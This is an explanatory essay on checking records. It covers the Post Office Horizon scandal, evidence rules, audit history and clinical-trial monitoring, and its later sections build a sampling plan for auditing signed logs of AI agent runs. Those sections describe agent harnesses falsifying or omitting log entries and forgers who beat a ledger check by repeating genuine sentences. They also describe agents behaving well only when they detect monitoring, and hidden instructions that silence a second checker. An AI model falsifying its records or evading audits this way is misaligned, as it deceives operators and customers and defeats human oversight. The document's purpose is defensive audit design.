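### A better record that the Post Office rarely opened

Despite these limits, the sealed data was more reliable than the management reports the Post Office normally used. In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a £76.09 phone bill. The Post Office's reporting system, Credence, listed the payment as reversed by the subpostmaster, who had to cover the amount himself. He denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. As Fraser points out, the error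 would not have been discovered if the subpostmaster had paid without disputing it.

The Post Office, which issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts in many of the years in dispute, argued that consulting the store for every one would be disproportionate. Fraser agreed for routine corrections, but saw no good reason not to consult it when a subpostmaster disputed the figures, least of all in a criminal case. The same approach would suit agent logs, with summaries for everyday use and the original record for disputes.

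Horizon also used a form of two-way reconciliation, automatically comparing many transactions with the records of the Post Office's clients, the outside organisations whose services the branches sold. This could show that two records disagreed but not which one was wrong. The Post Office decided that, generally without the audit data. Subpostmasters could see their detailed transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and often could not identify the cause of a discrepancy. Reconciliation with clients also can't check transactions that involve no client, such as moving cash from one till to another.

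Even a warning that reached the top of the Post Office did not guarantee an investigation. In July 2016, its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a published account of a Horizon error involving £24,000. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review, then called it off the same day. The Post Office redacted much of the email chain, and none of its witnesses explained the reversal.

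### What a second-hand signer has to know in US courts

US federal courts accept a signer who did not witness the recorded events but can explain how the organisation makes and keeps its records. Requiring an eyewitness for every record would be impractical, since a bank would struggle to produce the clerk who handled each payment ten years ago.

| Federal Rule of Evidence | What the signer must be able to state | What the other side can still dispute |
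|---|---|---|
| 803(6) | Someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time, and the business made and kept such records as a regular practice | Whether the source or the method was trustworthy |
| 902(11) | The same, in a written certificate instead of live testimony | The same, after notice and a chance to inspect the record |
| 902(13) | An electronic process or system produced the record and gives accurate results | Whether what the record states is true |

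Most foreclosures went through state courts, where these rules did not apply, but many states have similar ones. Such rules do not require a servicer's employee to have watched any payment arrive. Stephan probably would not have qualified under them, however, because he didn't know how the payment data got into the system or what kept it accurate.

Rule 902(13) is the closest fit for an agent's log, because no person writes the entries. The rule's official note gives the example of a defamation case in which a qualified person certifies how somebody retrieved a web page. The certificate can establish that the page is authentic, but the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. Likewise, an engineer's certificate for a harness could help prove that the agent wrote "all tests passed", but not that the tests had passed.

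A certificate under this rule can also be as uninformative as Dunks's paragraph. The other side should ask what the signer tested, which faults the operator already knows about, and who could change an entry before the system sealed it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707, which US judges have been considering since 2025, would address a different problem, AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. Normally, a party offering an expert must show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a party might avoid this test by submitting an AI system's conclusion through a technician who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the AI's conclusion. Furman adds that the usual rule against second-hand statements probably wouldn't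 help, because its purpose is to allow cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while others replied that such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

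In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule and set it aside for further study. The new draft covers only AI, while the first covered all "machine-generated" evidence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its output, and would require notice to the other side. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body also declined to move the proposal forward in June. LexVisio reports plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

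Even then, the rule would probably not apply to most entries in an agent's log. An entry showing that an email was sent at 10:02, for example, records an event and offers no expert opinion. The rule would be much more likely to apply to an AI analyst's conclusion that a transcript shows deception, like those that Wijk and colleagues used at OpenAI.

### The English presumption that computers work

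Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A defendant can rebut this presumption, but the other side usually holds the evidence of a fault. Fujitsu kept Horizon's error logs, and even in the 2019 case it handed over several thousand of them only during the trial or well after it. A subpostmaster facing prosecution alone had little chance of finding the relevant one. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and held that the prosecutions had been an abuse of process. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call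 for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases.

Bringing back section 69 would not be enough to protect defendants. Fujitsu's witnesses kept signing a standard paragraph that closely followed its wording long after the law had stopped requiring it, and this assurance protected nobody. Parliament could do more by requiring the party that relies on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults and its logs of who could change the data.

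## Stock counts and clinical trials: what direct observation catches

Courts usually test a record only after someone disputes it, but financial auditors and clinical-trial monitors routinely compare records with the goods on a shelf, what a customer says they owe, or a patient's medical notes. Much of this checking became standard practice for auditors only after a fraud came to light in December 1938.

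### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson & Robbins was an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its 1937 accounts, certified by the accounting firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., showed assets of more than $87 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that about $19 million of this did not exist. Its 1940 summary, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), lists the fictitious assets as $10 million of stock, $9 million of customer debts and $75,000 of cash.

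The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. One was assistant treasurer, one ran the warehouse at Bridgeport, Connecticut, and one managed a set of dummy firms. McKesson's records showed it buying crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers and selling them abroad through an agent, with a Montreal bank handling the payments. The suppliers, agent and bank were inventions or fronts. The foreign customers were real companies, but they had done no such business with McKesson.

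The auditors checked many documents. They testified that they had received stock sheets signed or initialled by employees in the years when the drugs were supposedly at Bridgeport, according to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body. They compared items with the running stock records and checked the arithmetic. From 1935, the Canadian suppliers supposedly held the drugs, and forged letters confirming the quantities came by post directly to the auditors' office. All the other documents, including certificates of quantity and condition signed by company officials, came from inside the company.

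The auditors did not write to the customers. They raised the idea with Coster, who asked them not to. They also thought it unnecessary, because customers seemed to be paying promptly and the agent had guaranteed losses up to $900,000.

McKesson's cash also looked right, because in the early years the company paid real money to false suppliers and most of it came back disguised as payments from customers. Over the life of the fraud, it paid out about $24.8 million this way, and all but $2.9 million returned. Later, paper statements from the false bank increasingly replaced these transfers.

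Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could be expected to catch a conspiracy led by a company's own president. The SEC took this to imply that only a check of every transaction would have exposed the fraud, and it disagreed. Such a check would have had the same staff read more of the same false documents, whereas inspecting the stock and writing to the customers would have revealed the overstatement. The auditors had also overlooked warning signs over 14 years. The SEC found that about 97 per cent of their time went on units that the fraud did not touch. If that share applied to the 21,000 hours of the 1937 audit, about 630 hours were left for the remaining units, which held 30 per cent of the reported assets.

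In 1939, the American Institute of Accountants began requiring auditors, wherever practicable and reasonable, to attend the stock count if stock was a material part of the accounts and to write directly to debtors if the debts were significant. Both steps had been optional. The Institute's report on the change opens its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948).

By attending the stock counts, auditors would have discovered the empty shelves at Bridgeport before 1935, but not the later arrangement, in which the goods were supposedly in Canada. Under the new rules, auditors could still accept a letter from the custodian for stock in outside warehouses, which is what the auditors in this case had received. If the amount was significant, they also had to make further inquiries. Here, that could have meant visiting the suppliers or checking whether they were real businesses.

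### From the list to the shelf and back

The modern rules for auditing stock are in ISA 501, an international standard. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, published the UK version, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501* (2009), which has been updated several times since. Australia's version, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 501 Audit Evidence* (2023), conforms to the same international paragraphs on stock.

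The company's staff count the stock. The auditor reviews their instructions, watches whether they follow them, inspects the goods and makes test counts in both directions, as in two-way reconciliation. Suppose a warehouse list shows 1,000 crates, but 60 of them are invented and ten crates on the shelves are not listed. Checking the list against the shelves can reveal invented crates, and checking the shelves against the list can reveal unlisted ones.

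- **From list to shelf:** the auditor picks entries from the list and looks for the crates. This can expose the 60 inventions.
- **From shelf to list:** the auditor picks crates and looks for their entries. This can expose the ten omissions.

The company's motive affects which direction matters more. A company that wants to impress investors tends to invent stock, while one that wants to reduce its taxable profit may leave some out.

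The auditor can also keep copies of the completed count sheets, so that nobody can change the figures unnoticed between the count and the final accounts. It also helps if the counters don't know the book figures, because people who know the expected answer may stop counting when they reach it. If the count isn't held on the date of the accounts, the auditor has to test the stock movements in between. Danger to the auditor may excuse not attending, but inconvenience or cost alone does not.

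Watching a count establishes that goods exist and helps to identify damaged or obsolete ones. It doesn't establish who owns them, and it provides little evidence of what they are worth. British auditors now seem to have more trouble with value than with existence. In the FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, which covers inspections of the twelve largest firms over two annual cycles to 2024/25, 78 per cent of the key findings on stock concerned its cost or valuation. The other 22 per cent concerned weak testing of controls over its existence, including count differences that auditors hadn't properly followed up. These percentages are shares of the problems found, so they don't show how many audits had problems.

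### Writing to the customer

An auditor can't count a debt, but can ask the customer about it. ISA 505 covers such requests, called external confirmations. The UK text in the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) requires the auditor to control the process from start to finish:

1. The auditor decides what to ask and chooses someone who should know the answer.
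2. The auditor tests some or all of the addresses before using them.
3. The auditor sends the request, with instructions to reply directly to the auditor.
4. The auditor investigates any disagreement, and follows up doubtful replies, for example by telephoning the sender.

The usual confirmation request asks the customer whether a stated balance is correct. A busy customer may agree without checking. A "blank" request asks the customer to fill in the amount, which is harder to answer carelessly but tends to get fewer replies. A negative request asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong, so the auditor can't tell whether a silent customer agreed or threw the letter away. The international standard allows negative requests under strict conditions, but the UK now bans them. According to *Updating and enhancing external audit confirmations*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW,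 enforcement cases prompted the UK to revise its standard, and some firms had not attempted confirmation at all.

Coster's request not to contact customers would lead to more checks today. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit* explains that the auditor must ask for the reasons, look for evidence that they are valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and find another way to get the evidence customers would have provided.

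The last of these duties, to seek other evidence when no reply comes, is the weak one. For customer debts, the standard's examples of such evidence include later cash receipts and shipping documents. Price Waterhouse had examined both, but Coster's group had forged them. An auditor who gets no reply and relies on documents from the company is therefore in much the same position as Price Waterhouse was in 1937.

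Confirmation also works poorly when the other party is taking part in the fraud. Checking an address shows that mail will arrive, but not that the business there is independent. A letter about a recorded debt also cannot reveal a debt that the company left out of its records, just as a stock count that starts from the inventory list cannot reveal unlisted items.

### Oil floating on water

An observer can look at the right thing in the right place and still be deceived if the party under inspection controls what the observer sees. The best-known example is the salad oil fraud of 1963. Norman Miller, who covered it for the Wall Street Journal, describes it in *The Great Salad Oil Swindle* (1965).

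Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, run by Anthony De Angelis, stored soybean and other oils in tanks at Bayonne, New Jersey. A subsidiary of American Express inspected the tanks and issued warehouse receipts for the oil, and Allied used the receipts as security for loans. Many of the tanks held mostly water. Oil floats on water, so a thin layer on top made a tank look full of oil through the hatch. Pipes between the tanks also let Allied move the same oil around ahead of the inspectors. When Allied collapsed in November 1963, its lenders and American Express faced losses of at least $150 million.

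Each trick calls for its own safeguard:

| Trick | What the observer sees | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tanks before the visit | Full tanks | Arrive unannounced |
| Pump oil from one tank to the next during the visit | The same oil, several times | Measure all the tanks at once, or seal the valves until the last one is done |
| Float oil on water | The right depth of liquid, with oil at the surface | Take samples from several depths, including the bottom |
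| Fit a narrow oil-filled chamber under the usual hatch | Oil at every depth | The observer chooses where to open the tank |

Suppose Allied has ten tanks and enough oil to fill three. If an inspector measures three tanks a day in an order Allied knows, Allied can move the oil between visits so that the inspector has found all ten full by the fourth day. An inspector who arrives without warning and seals every valve before measuring will find only three full. If there is time to open only one tank, the chance that it is one without oil is 70 per cent if the inspector picks at random and almost zero if Allied chooses.

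The safeguards only work together, because a surprise visit won't reveal water that is always in the tanks if the inspector measures only the depth of the liquid. None of the safeguards would reveal that a company had pledged the same oil to two lenders. To find that out, the auditor has to ask the lenders, as ISA 501 suggests when a third party holds stock that the company has pledged.

A comparison with outside figures might have exposed the fraud without anyone opening a tank. By some accounts, the oil that Allied claimed to own exceeded official estimates of the entire country's stock. In 1960, an anonymous caller also told American Express how the tanks were rigged. Its inspectors found water in some of them, but the company went on issuing receipts for another three years.

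### Checking trial data against medical notes

In a clinical trial, hospital or clinic staff take notes on what happens to each patient and enter selected items in a form for the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial. In source data verification, a monitor working for the sponsor visits the site and compares the form with the original notes. For many years, sponsors commonly paid monitors to check every item.

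Sheetz and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, measured the effect of source data verification in 1,168 trials run by 53 companies. On average, sites corrected 3.7 per cent of the data after first entering it. Monitors' source data verification prompted corrections to only 1.1 per cent of all the data. Other checks, such as automatic queries about impossible values, led to most of the remaining corrections.

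The study was part of an effort by large drug companies to replace full checking with something cheaper, so its sponsors had an interest in the result. It also counted all corrections equally, although a wrong date of death matters more than a misspelt drug name, and it could not count errors that the monitors missed.

In a smaller study, *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith and colleagues (2012) analysed one trial with and without full checking to see whether the corrections changed the answer. The main result was a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. It was 1.18 in both analyses, and also when the researchers took survival data from an outside source, which cost much less than sending monitors to the hospitals.

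The finding did not hold for tumour shrinkage, which is partly a matter of judgement. The odds ratio in favour of one treatment was 2.45 without checking and 1.67 with it, mostly because of differences in the scans. A monitor can confirm that a doctor recorded a tumour as smaller, but not that it shrank. The researchers suggested having an independent panel judge this from the scans, without knowing who received which treatment.

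### Fewer visits, chosen by risk

Risk-based monitoring concentrates on the patients' safety and the data that decide the result, and sends monitors where problems seem most likely. Researchers have tested it in several ways:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADAMON (Brosteanu and colleagues, 2017) | Sites in 11 trials, assigned at random to extensive or risk-adapted visits | About six in ten audited patients had a major problem in either group |
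| Cochrane review (Klatte and colleagues, 2021) | ADAMON pooled with a second large study | Risk ratio for major or critical problems 1.03, 95% interval 0.81 to 1.33 |
| TEMPER (Stenning and colleagues, 2018) | 42 sites that central data had flagged, each matched with an unflagged site | New major or critical problems at 88% of flagged sites and 81% of the others |

In ADAMON, auditors later examined patients' records from both groups. The extensive group had received more than twice as many visits, with no measurable benefit, so sponsors may be able to make fewer visits safely. But so many patients' records had major problems that the study is at least as much evidence against the old method as for the new one.

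The pooled ratio of 1.03 suggests little difference, but its interval is consistent with risk-based monitoring producing anywhere from a fifth fewer serious problems to a third more. The difference in cost is less uncertain, as Klatte and colleagues found that extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much as risk-based monitoring.

TEMPER illustrates the risk of relying on central data alone. Its flags barely distinguished sites with serious problems from those without, and at most sites the visits found serious problems that central monitoring had missed. The flags performed better when the researchers excluded problems with renewing patients' consent, with serious problems at 86 per cent of flagged sites and 60 per cent of the others. But a sponsor who visited only flagged sites would still have missed many serious problems.

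### Numbers that look invented

Central statistical monitoring compares each site's data with data from all the others. Made-up data tends to contain patterns that this comparison can reveal, such as too little variation, few extreme values, a preference for certain final digits or appointments on public holidays. A monitor who checks one patient's form against that patient's notes can't see these patterns, because each invented value is plausible by itself.

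Van den Bor and colleagues (2017) tested a simple procedure for detecting fraud on a real trial with one known fraudulent centre. The procedure runs seven analyses on the data that centres collect when patients join. Each analysis flags about the most unusual tenth of centres, and any centre with three or more flags gets a closer look. The researchers repeated the procedure as data accumulated, and it caught the fraudulent centre in most of the runs.

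If the seven analyses were independent, an honest centre would collect three or more flags with probability

1 − (0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.026

so a trial with 100 honest centres would investigate two or three of them for nothing. In practice, the analyses overlap, and an honest centre that is odd in one respect is likelier to be odd in another.

A single known fraud is little evidence of how many others the method would catch. The method needs enough patients at each centre to show a pattern, and it can miss someone who copies a genuine patient's results with small changes. If a fault affects every centre equally, none will stand out. A flag can also have an innocent explanation, such as a badly calibrated scale or an older local population, so somebody still has to visit the centre.

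### When the medical notes are false

Source data verification compares trial forms with patient notes, so it offers little protection when the notes describe patients who don't exist. *A Doctor's Drug Studies Turn Into Fraud* (Eichenwald and Kolata, The New York Times, 1999) describes such a case from the 1990s. The staff of Robert Fiddes, a doctor who ran drug trials in California, invented patients and submitted other people's samples for them. In one antibiotic study, they bought bacteria from a commercial supplier and sent them to a laboratory as patient specimens. When monitors compared the forms with the notes, the two matched because the same office had written both. The fraud came out because a former employee reported it, and Fiddes went to prison.

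The laboratory in the antibiotic study was independent and honest, and it did find bacteria in the samples. But the samples came from the person under inspection, as did the letters from McKesson's suppliers and the oil at the top of Allied's tanks. A check would have had to reach the patients, for example by comparing names with a hospital's admission records or by asking patients whether they had attended. This is harder than writing to a company's customers because sponsors normally receive data under code numbers to keep patients' identities confidential.

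The current international guideline for clinical trials is ICH E6(R3), which a council of drug regulators and industry bodies adopted in January 2025. The EU began applying it in July 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration published it that September. Under the guideline, sponsors should match the amount and type of monitoring to the risks, using site visits, remote checks and central analysis as appropriate. They do not have to check every item, but may compare a sample of the reported data with the source records and adjust the sample based on what they find.

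Under the guideline, the sponsor should also not have exclusive control of the data that sites enter, so that it cannot change them without leaving a trace. This safeguard does not protect the sponsor from a doctor who invents a patient.

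## How many signed records to check: a sampling plan for 10,000 agent runs

An auditor who checks only a sample of records has to decide how many to check and how to select them. Suppose an operator gives an auditor the signed records of 10,000 agent runs from one quarter. Every signature verifies, and the auditor can carry out at most 1,000 checks. A record counts as false if it contains an invented or rewritten entry or omits an event it should include. The detection rates in this hypothetical example come from the coding-agent tests by Dai and colleagues.

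### The chance of finding one false record

Let p be the share of records that are false and s the detection rate, the share of false records that a check reports as false. One check on a randomly chosen record finds a false one with probability ps, and misses with probability 1 − ps. If the auditor makes n such checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − ps)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

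1 − (1 − ps)^n

For a 95 per cent chance, (1 − ps)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps).

If 100 of the 10,000 records are false, p is 1 per cent, and a perfect check needs a sample of 299 records. Comparison with an outside ledger, which found 109 of 115 alterations, needs 315. The table also includes the readers from the same tests and shows how many honest records each check would wrongly flag.

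| Check | Detection rate | Records needed | False alarms on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 299 | 0 |
| Comparison with the ledger | 94.8% | 315 | 3 to 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 351 | about 146 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 610 | about 30 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 809 | about 80 |

The formula assumes that the auditor puts each record back after drawing it. If the auditor doesn't, a perfect check needs 294 records instead of 299, a difference too small to matter here.

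The detection rate matters more, and it varies with the kind of alteration. Sonnet's rate averaged 49 per cent but was only 39 per cent for removed entries. If every false record had an entry removed, the auditor would need 767 readings instead of 610.

The detection rate also falls when the forger knows the rules. Dai and colleagues gave a model the ledger's checking rules and had it write 100 fabrications. The original check caught all 65 that used new text and missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. At a detection rate of 65 per cent, the auditor needs to check 460 records. A forger who had discovered the gap would only repeat genuine sentences, and then no sample would be large enough. A one-line fix closed the gap and stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

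### What false alarms cost

Every plan in the table yields about three real finds, because reaching 95 per cent requires nps to be about 3. The plans differ mainly in how many honest records somebody has to clear. If each takes half an hour, clearing Sonnet's false alarms takes 15 hours and clearing Gemini's takes 73, even though Gemini needs far fewer readings.

The number of false alarms from the ledger depends on how well its exemptions fit the record format. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the ledger flagged 37 of 115 honest records, and at that rate the auditor would get about 100 false alarms in this example. With the full set of exemptions, it flagged 1 of 115, which would mean about three false alarms.

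*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators. When there are too few people to review what an AI system flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Partial investment in AI monitoring can then create a backlog of unreviewed flags instead of deterring violations.

A flag from a reader is also only a suspicion until someone confirms it or rules it out with evidence the harness didn't write. An auditor who has that evidence could have checked the records against it from the start.

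An auditor who has a ledger for every run and a script to compare the ledgers with the signed records has little reason to sample. Checking all 10,000 records this way would find about 95 of the 100 false ones. The script would also flag about 86 honest records if its exemptions are well tested, or nearly 3,200 if the format is unfamiliar. The limit is then the staff time needed to review the flags, and the auditor may have to sample them.

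Sampling saves more when each check is expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the outside investigation at OpenAI spent roughly $400,000 on model fees for about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, checking 299 records would cost about $92,000, and checking all 10,000 would cost about $3.1 million. Most audits should cost less per record, because those transcripts were unusually long and the investigators analyzed them intensively.

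### When the sample is clean

Suppose the auditor checks 300 records without error and finds none that are false. If 1 per cent of all records were false, this would happen only about one time in 20. The auditor can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 1 per cent are false.

If a perfect check finds no false records in a random sample of n, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of false records, p, is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. If the check catches only a fraction s of false records, the limit becomes 3/(ns). If Sonnet caught half of false records and flagged none in a sample of 300, the limit would be 2 per cent, and up to about 200 of the 10,000 could still be false.

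If three of the 300 records were false, the best estimate would be 1 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent interval would run from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or about 20 to 290 false records. That is a wide range to report to a customer, and only a larger sample would narrow it.

### Ten false records in 10,000

An auditor who samples 299 records will probably miss rare problems, such as one fraudulent payment or a handful of data leaks. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 records are false. The sample covers about 3 per cent of the total, so each false record has a 97 per cent chance of being left out. The chance that all ten are left out is 0.9701^10, or 74 per cent, so the auditor has a 26 per cent chance of finding any.

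For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten false records, the auditor has to check about 2,600 of the 10,000, since the chance of missing all ten is then about 0.74^10, or just under 0.05. The simple formula, which assumes that each record is put back after it is checked, gives 2,995, which is too high. The number rises to about 2,730 with the ledger's detection rate and to about 5,280 with Sonnet's, more than half of all the records.

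If a single record is false, an auditor would need to check 9,500 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, even with a perfect check. Comparing all 10,000 with the ledger would find it only 94.8 per cent of the time. The budget of 1,000 checks is enough to estimate the general quality of the records, but it is unlikely to find one bad run unless the auditor knows where to look.

### Checking every large payment

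Suppose 200 of the runs made a payment above £10,000. An undetected false record among them would cost the customer £50,000 on average, compared with £100 for one among the other 9,800. One more check in a group saves p × s × L on average, where L is the average loss for that group. With p at 1 per cent and s at the ledger's detection rate, a check on a large payment saves £474 and a check on any other run saves 95 pence.

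Every check in a group saves the same amount, so the auditor should finish the group with the highest saving per pound spent on checking before starting the next. This is why the auditor should check all 200 records in this group. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them. If one record in the group were false, the sample would catch it 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for a full check.

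By the same arithmetic, the other 9,800 are hardly worth checking at 95 pence each, but this assumes that the auditor already knows p for that group, and only a sample can measure it. It is also easier to hide things in a group that nobody checks, and the auditor may misjudge where the risk lies, as happened in the clinical trial where flagged and unflagged sites had serious problems almost equally often.

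The auditor must not use the signed records to decide which runs are in the high-consequence group, because a harness that falsifies a payment can also falsify its size. The payment provider's list is a better source. The auditor should also add up the payments to each payee. Otherwise, three payments of £9,000 to the same payee will each fall below the limit and be left out of the group.

### Events that are missing from the log

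An auditor who samples records from the log can find false entries in them. Comparing each sampled record with a ledger can also reveal events missing from the record of that run. But no sample of the log, however large, can include a run that has no record.

To find events missing from the signed records, the auditor has to sample from an independent record, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did with 100 messages from the agents' board. Suppose the mail gateway's log contains 4,800 external emails from the agent's account. The auditor draws 300 at random and looks for them in the signed records. If 30 are missing, the best estimate is that 10 per cent of the gateway's emails, or 480, are missing from the records, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 340 to 670. If none are missing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 per cent, or 48 emails.

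Both estimates cover only the mail that the gateway logged.

### Estimating what both lists missed

The two lists together can sometimes give an estimate of the total number of events, including those on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose the signed records list n₁ = 5,400 external emails and the gateway, which drops some entries when it is busy, lists n₂ = 4,800. The lists have m = 4,320 in common. The records therefore contain 90 per cent of the gateway's emails. If being on one list has nothing to do with being on the other, they should also contain about 90 per cent of all emails, so n₁/N = m/n₂, which gives

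N = n₁n₂ / m = 5,400 × 4,800 / 4,320 = 6,000

The lists hold 5,880 different emails between them, which leaves an estimated 120 on neither.

Suppose the agent sent another 1,000 emails through a web service that neither the harness nor the gateway records. The true total is now 7,000, but n₁, n₂, m and the estimate do not change. The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, because an email that one list is likely to miss is often one that the other is likely to miss too. This makes m too large relative to n₁ and n₂.

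Two other errors can distort the estimate. First, the estimate assumes that every listed email is real, but the 1,080 emails found only in the signed records could be invented. If they all were, n₁ would be 4,320 and the estimate would fall to 4,800. Second, if 5 per cent of the true matches were missed because the two systems wrote addresses differently, m would be 4,104 and the estimate would rise to about 6,316.

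The method also works for reviewers. If one reviewer finds 40 false records, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50, of which both reviewers missed four. The estimate is useful only if the reviewers tend to miss different records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an imaginary audit in which the second checker is an agent from the same model family, using the same connections to the data. A hidden instruction that kept the original agent from raising a flag would tend to stop the checker from raising one too. The paper grades this arrangement no better than having no second agent. The two agents would flag mostly the same records, so the formula would give a low estimate of missed records even if both had missed many.

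*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also assumes independence when it combines checks on a single claim. If check k has detection rate s_k, the combined rate is 1 − ∏(1 − s_k). Sonnet and the ledger together would reach 1 − 0.51 × 0.052, or 97 per cent, if their misses were independent. The proposed method adds checks in order of detection per unit of cost until the budget runs out, which can produce a poor choice. Suppose a reading by Sonnet costs £1, a ledger comparison costs £10, and the auditor has £10 per record. The method picks Sonnet first because it gives more detection per pound, leaving too little money for the ledger. The detection rate is then 49 per cent, whereas the ledger alone would have given 94.8. With so few checks, the auditor can try every combination instead.

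### Choosing the records after the operator has signed

All of these formulas fail if the operator knows which records the auditor will check. An operator with 100 false records and advance notice of the sample only has to correct the ones in it, about ten in a sample of 1,000, and every check will come up clean. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor picks a long secret number and publishes its fingerprint.
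2. The operator signs all 10,000 records and gives an outside party a checkpoint.
3. The auditor secures copies of the independent records for every run.
4. A public source, such as a lottery draw, produces a random number that nobody could have known earlier.
5. The auditor combines the two numbers into a seed, computes H(seed, record number) for every record, sorts the results and checks the records at the top of the list.
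6. When the checks are over, the auditor reveals the secret number, and anyone can repeat the selection.

The operator cannot work out which records will be checked from the lottery result alone, because the list also depends on the auditor's secret. The lottery prevents the auditor from choosing a convenient sample, which protects both the operator and the customer.

Auditors are most likely to skip step 3, because it means collecting evidence, most of which they will never use. But a model provider may keep its copies of the traffic only briefly, and if the operator's own IT department runs the gateway, the department can delete damaging records once it knows the list.

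The agent and its harness must also be unable to predict which runs will be checked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit for an agent that games the system, and randomises which claims it checks. Drawing the sample after the runs prevents prediction only if the agent and harness cannot tell which runs may be audited. If the operator switches on the outside ledger only for those runs, a harness that can detect the ledger can behave well when it is on and misbehave when it is off.

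### Planting false records

Detection rates from seven-minute coding tasks may not apply to the auditor's own reviewers. The auditor can measure their rate by planting records known to be false among the genuine ones. If the reviewers report 40 of 50 planted records, their detection rate is about 80 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 66 to 90.

A planted record has been altered and no longer matches its signature, so someone other than the reviewers has to verify the signatures beforehand and pass on only the contents. The alterations must not leave accidental traces, a problem that took Dai and colleagues five rounds to fix. They should also include every kind of falsehood that matters to the customer, since reviewers who are good at spotting invented events may be poor at spotting omissions. Someone outside the review team has to keep the list of planted records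 and remove them before anyone counts the results.

Even then, the measured rate probably overstates how well reviewers perform, because reviewers who come across one false record in every 20 files are likely to read more carefully than reviewers who haven't seen one for a month.

### Spending the 1,000 checks

The budget could go like this:

| What the auditor checks | Checks | Drawn from | What a clean result would support |
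|---|---|---|---|
| Every run with a large payment | 200 | The payment provider's list | Any one false record had an 80% chance of being found |
| A random sample of other runs | 450 | The 9,800 remaining signed records | No more than about 0.8% false, or 80 records |
| A random sample of emails | 300 | The gateway's log | No more than about 1% missing from the records, or 48 emails |
| Planted false records | 50 | Altered copies | Nothing about the operator, but they supply the 80% above |

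If the reviewers' true detection rate is 66 per cent, the bottom of its range, the limit for the 9,800 runs rises to about 1 per cent, or 100 records. For the large payments, a one-in-five chance of missing a false record is uncomfortably high. A different kind of check on the same 200 runs would be a better use of money than checking 200 more runs at random.

The auditor also has to decide in advance how to respond to a false record. One false record in a sample of 450 represents about 22 among the 9,800, before allowing for those the reviewers missed, so the auditor should find the cause and check other runs that share it rather than correct only that record. In the coding-agent tests, one harness produced 31 of the 33 misleading records.

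### Whether rare audits deter an agent

So far p has been a fixed number, but an agent that expects an audit may change what it does. Gans and Holden study this with an economic model in their October 2026 working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, which appeared without peer review.

In the model, a provider sets the agent's objective, including its rewards and penalties, and decides how often to audit. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and can put effort into hiding the unauthorised one. Gans and Holden start from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which misconduct isn't worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds the gain. A large penalty can therefore make up for rare inspections. Penalties for people are limited because people can't pay fines larger than their wealth and can refuse a job on such terms. A provider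 can write a much larger penalty into an agent's training objective.

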